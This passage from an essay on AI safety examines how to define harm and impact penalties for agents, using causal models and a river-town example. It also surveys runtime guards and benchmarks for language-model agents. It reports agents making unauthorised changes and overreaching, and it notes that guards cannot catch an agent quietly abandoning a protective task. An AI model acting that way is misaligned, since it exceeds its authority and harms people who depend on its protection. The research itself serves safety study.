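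Some entries would be missing or disputed. Nobody would have recorded the bank of stones that protects the town by luck, so the designers would have to choose how to classify unrecorded protections. In doing so, they would decide the cases on which McMahan and Woollard disagree.

How much generality this gives up is debatable. Krakovna, crediting the researcher Rohin Shah, told AXRP that a measure with no information about human values probably can't be useful. In an example from Armstrong, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, and whether that matters depends on whether the water was special. Krakovna also thought that a separate impact penalty would have an advantage even if it contained human preferences, because people could inspect that part of the reward on its own.

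But a record of who provided and who owns what is a different kind of information from a list of what people value. Two otherwise identical towns can differ in who built the town wall. A deviation measure compares two states, so the designers would have to include the wall's history in the description of each state.

An easier option is to let people supply the missing information when it matters. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent ask its designer for feedback when the penalty is high. An agent about to move a wall could ask whose it is. This works only if the action counts as a loss under the baseline, so an agent with a no-op baseline would still leave the manual pump without asking.

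### Defining harm with causal models

Two groups of researchers have tried to define harm itself, using models that set out which events cause which. In *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), the harm of an action is the amount by which the affected person would have been better off under a default action. If every action has one certain result, this is

harm = max(U(default action) − U(actual action), 0)

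where U measures how well things go for that person. This is the truncated rule, with the person's own welfare as the source of value and the default action as the baseline. The agent then maximises U minus λ times the harm, so λ does the work of β.

The definition adds something when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so comparing averages can't separate them. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment harms nobody. Krakovna described the same difficulty on AXRP, using the example of a person who has a 10% chance of coming in to eat the sushi. The agent should leave the sushi alone whether or not he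 comes, and comparing with the average of the two futures gets this wrong.

Richens and colleagues also prove, under fairly weak conditions, that any objective based only on actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful choices after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains. If they are right, dropping the comparison with what would have happened doesn't free designers from the problem of choosing a baseline.

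In hard cases, the verdict depends mostly on the choice of default. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, the natural default is that she gives him nothing, so she does no harm. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Her conduct is the same in both cases, and Richens and colleagues choose between the defaults by asking whether she has an ethical obligation. When they applied their method to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, a dose slightly lower than the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. Few people would dispute the default they used there, a dose of zero, but the disagreement about the pump is entirely about which default to use.

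Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare in place of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- H1: The outcome leaves the person below the default level, d.
- H2: The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have turned out even worse (H3).

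Suppose the river is high, and the town's welfare is 1 if it is dry and 0 if it floods. The agent stops pumping and the town floods. If the agent had kept pumping, the town would have been dry, so stopping caused the flood and H2 holds. H3 holds too, because pumping would not have led to anything worse. H1 requires 0 to be less than d. If the town's default is to be dry, d is 1 and the agent strictly harms the town. If the town has no claim on anybody's pumping, d is 0 and the agent merely fails to benefit it.

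This result is the same whether the pump is manual or automatic. The definition allows an omission to be a cause, so missing a step at a manual pump counts the same as switching off an automatic one.

It also handles the two AI agents that would each open the flood gate if the other did not, where none of the inaction baselines counts the flood. Suppose one of them opens the gate. Beckers and colleagues test for causation while holding other facts as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the second agent did not open the gate, and suppose that the first had not opened it either, the town stays dry. So the first agent caused the flood, and it harmed the town if the default is that the town stays dry. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by leaving out the causal path that runs through the second agent. Beckers and colleagues reply that a modeller who can choose the paths has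 too much freedom to get the answer they want.

The definition is worse at separating parties with different duties. If a passing delivery drone could also have worked the pump, its failure to do so caused the flood in the same sense as the agent's did. So if d is 1 for the town, the drone also counts as having harmed it. The designers could set a separate default for each machine, but they would then be recording which machine had the job, as McMahan's rule requires.

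Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing d and regard this flexibility as an advantage. They think a waiter in the United States is harmed when a customer leaves no tip, while a waiter in a European country where nobody expects one is not. A professional golfer who has bought his caddy new clubs every season may harm the caddy by stopping. By that reasoning, a wall that an agent puts up every spring could become something site A is owed. Courts and philosophers can use a definition that shows them exactly where they disagree, but an agent at the pump needs a numerical value for d.

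The two groups disagree about which kind of default is better. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is an action, someone who performs it can never count as doing harm. They argue that a doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare allergic reaction has plainly harmed the patient, though she did what the default required. A baseline that never penalises the no-op has the same fault. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition classes some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in small models. Beckers and colleagues accept that the computation is intractable in general but expect real cases to involve few variables. That seems more plausible for a court examining one accident than for an agent checking every step it takes.

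Both definitions also depend on which options the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that swerves into a fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its passenger, Bob. If the car could only swerve or do nothing, it harmed Bob, but not strictly. Bob says it should have alerted him, because he could have avoided both crashes. If the model includes alerting Bob as an option, and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. Similarly, an agent whose pump is about to fail may be unable to keep the town dry but able to warn people. A no-op baseline does not penalize silence, whereas a causal model that includes a warning as an option would count the silence against the agent.

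### Tests on language-model agents

Researchers who study side effects now work mostly with language-model agents, which use software tools on a person's behalf. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) links this work to the older impact penalties and notes that researchers have mostly studied language models' side effects during evaluation. ToolEmu, for example, has a language model imitate the tools so that risky actions have no real consequences. Other systems restrict the agent while it runs. Progent gives each tool call only the privileges it needs, and POLAR blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

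These guards would treat the river town's three protections differently. Progent could keep the agent from touching the gate or the wall. How POLAR classified stopping the automatic pump would depend on whether it assessed the command or its consequences, since the agent can quickly reverse a stop command but can't reverse a flood. Neither guard could keep the agent from abandoning the manual pump, because the agent can do that without making a call they could block.

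The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* has a similar gap. It sets four kinds of trap: ambiguous requests, wrong targets, damage that spreads from one change to others, and overreach. Agents made unauthorised changes in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests, compared with an average of 8.4% for the other traps. An agent that deleted someone's flood alert without being asked would presumably fail, but one that quietly stopped sending alerts it had been sending for months would have made no change for the benchmark to count.

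Authorisation captures part of what the inaction baselines miss, because it separates an agent that moves the company's wall on the company's orders from one that moves it on its own initiative. But it can't show whether the company was entitled to give the order.

Tong and colleagues come closer to testing barrier removal. Their agent smashes a vat, and in one layout it takes a longer route to avoid breaking a second, empty one. But the first vat traps the person inside, so breaking it helps them. I found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests whether an agent withdraws aid or removes somebody's protection.

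Such a test would not be hard to design. The agent's task could be to free space on a server that also runs a nightly backup. In some versions the backup would run by itself, and in others the agent would have to start it each night. The versions could also differ in whether the agent or a colleague set up the backup, and in whether its owner had agreed to end it. Comparing the versions would show which of these differences affect the agent's behavior.
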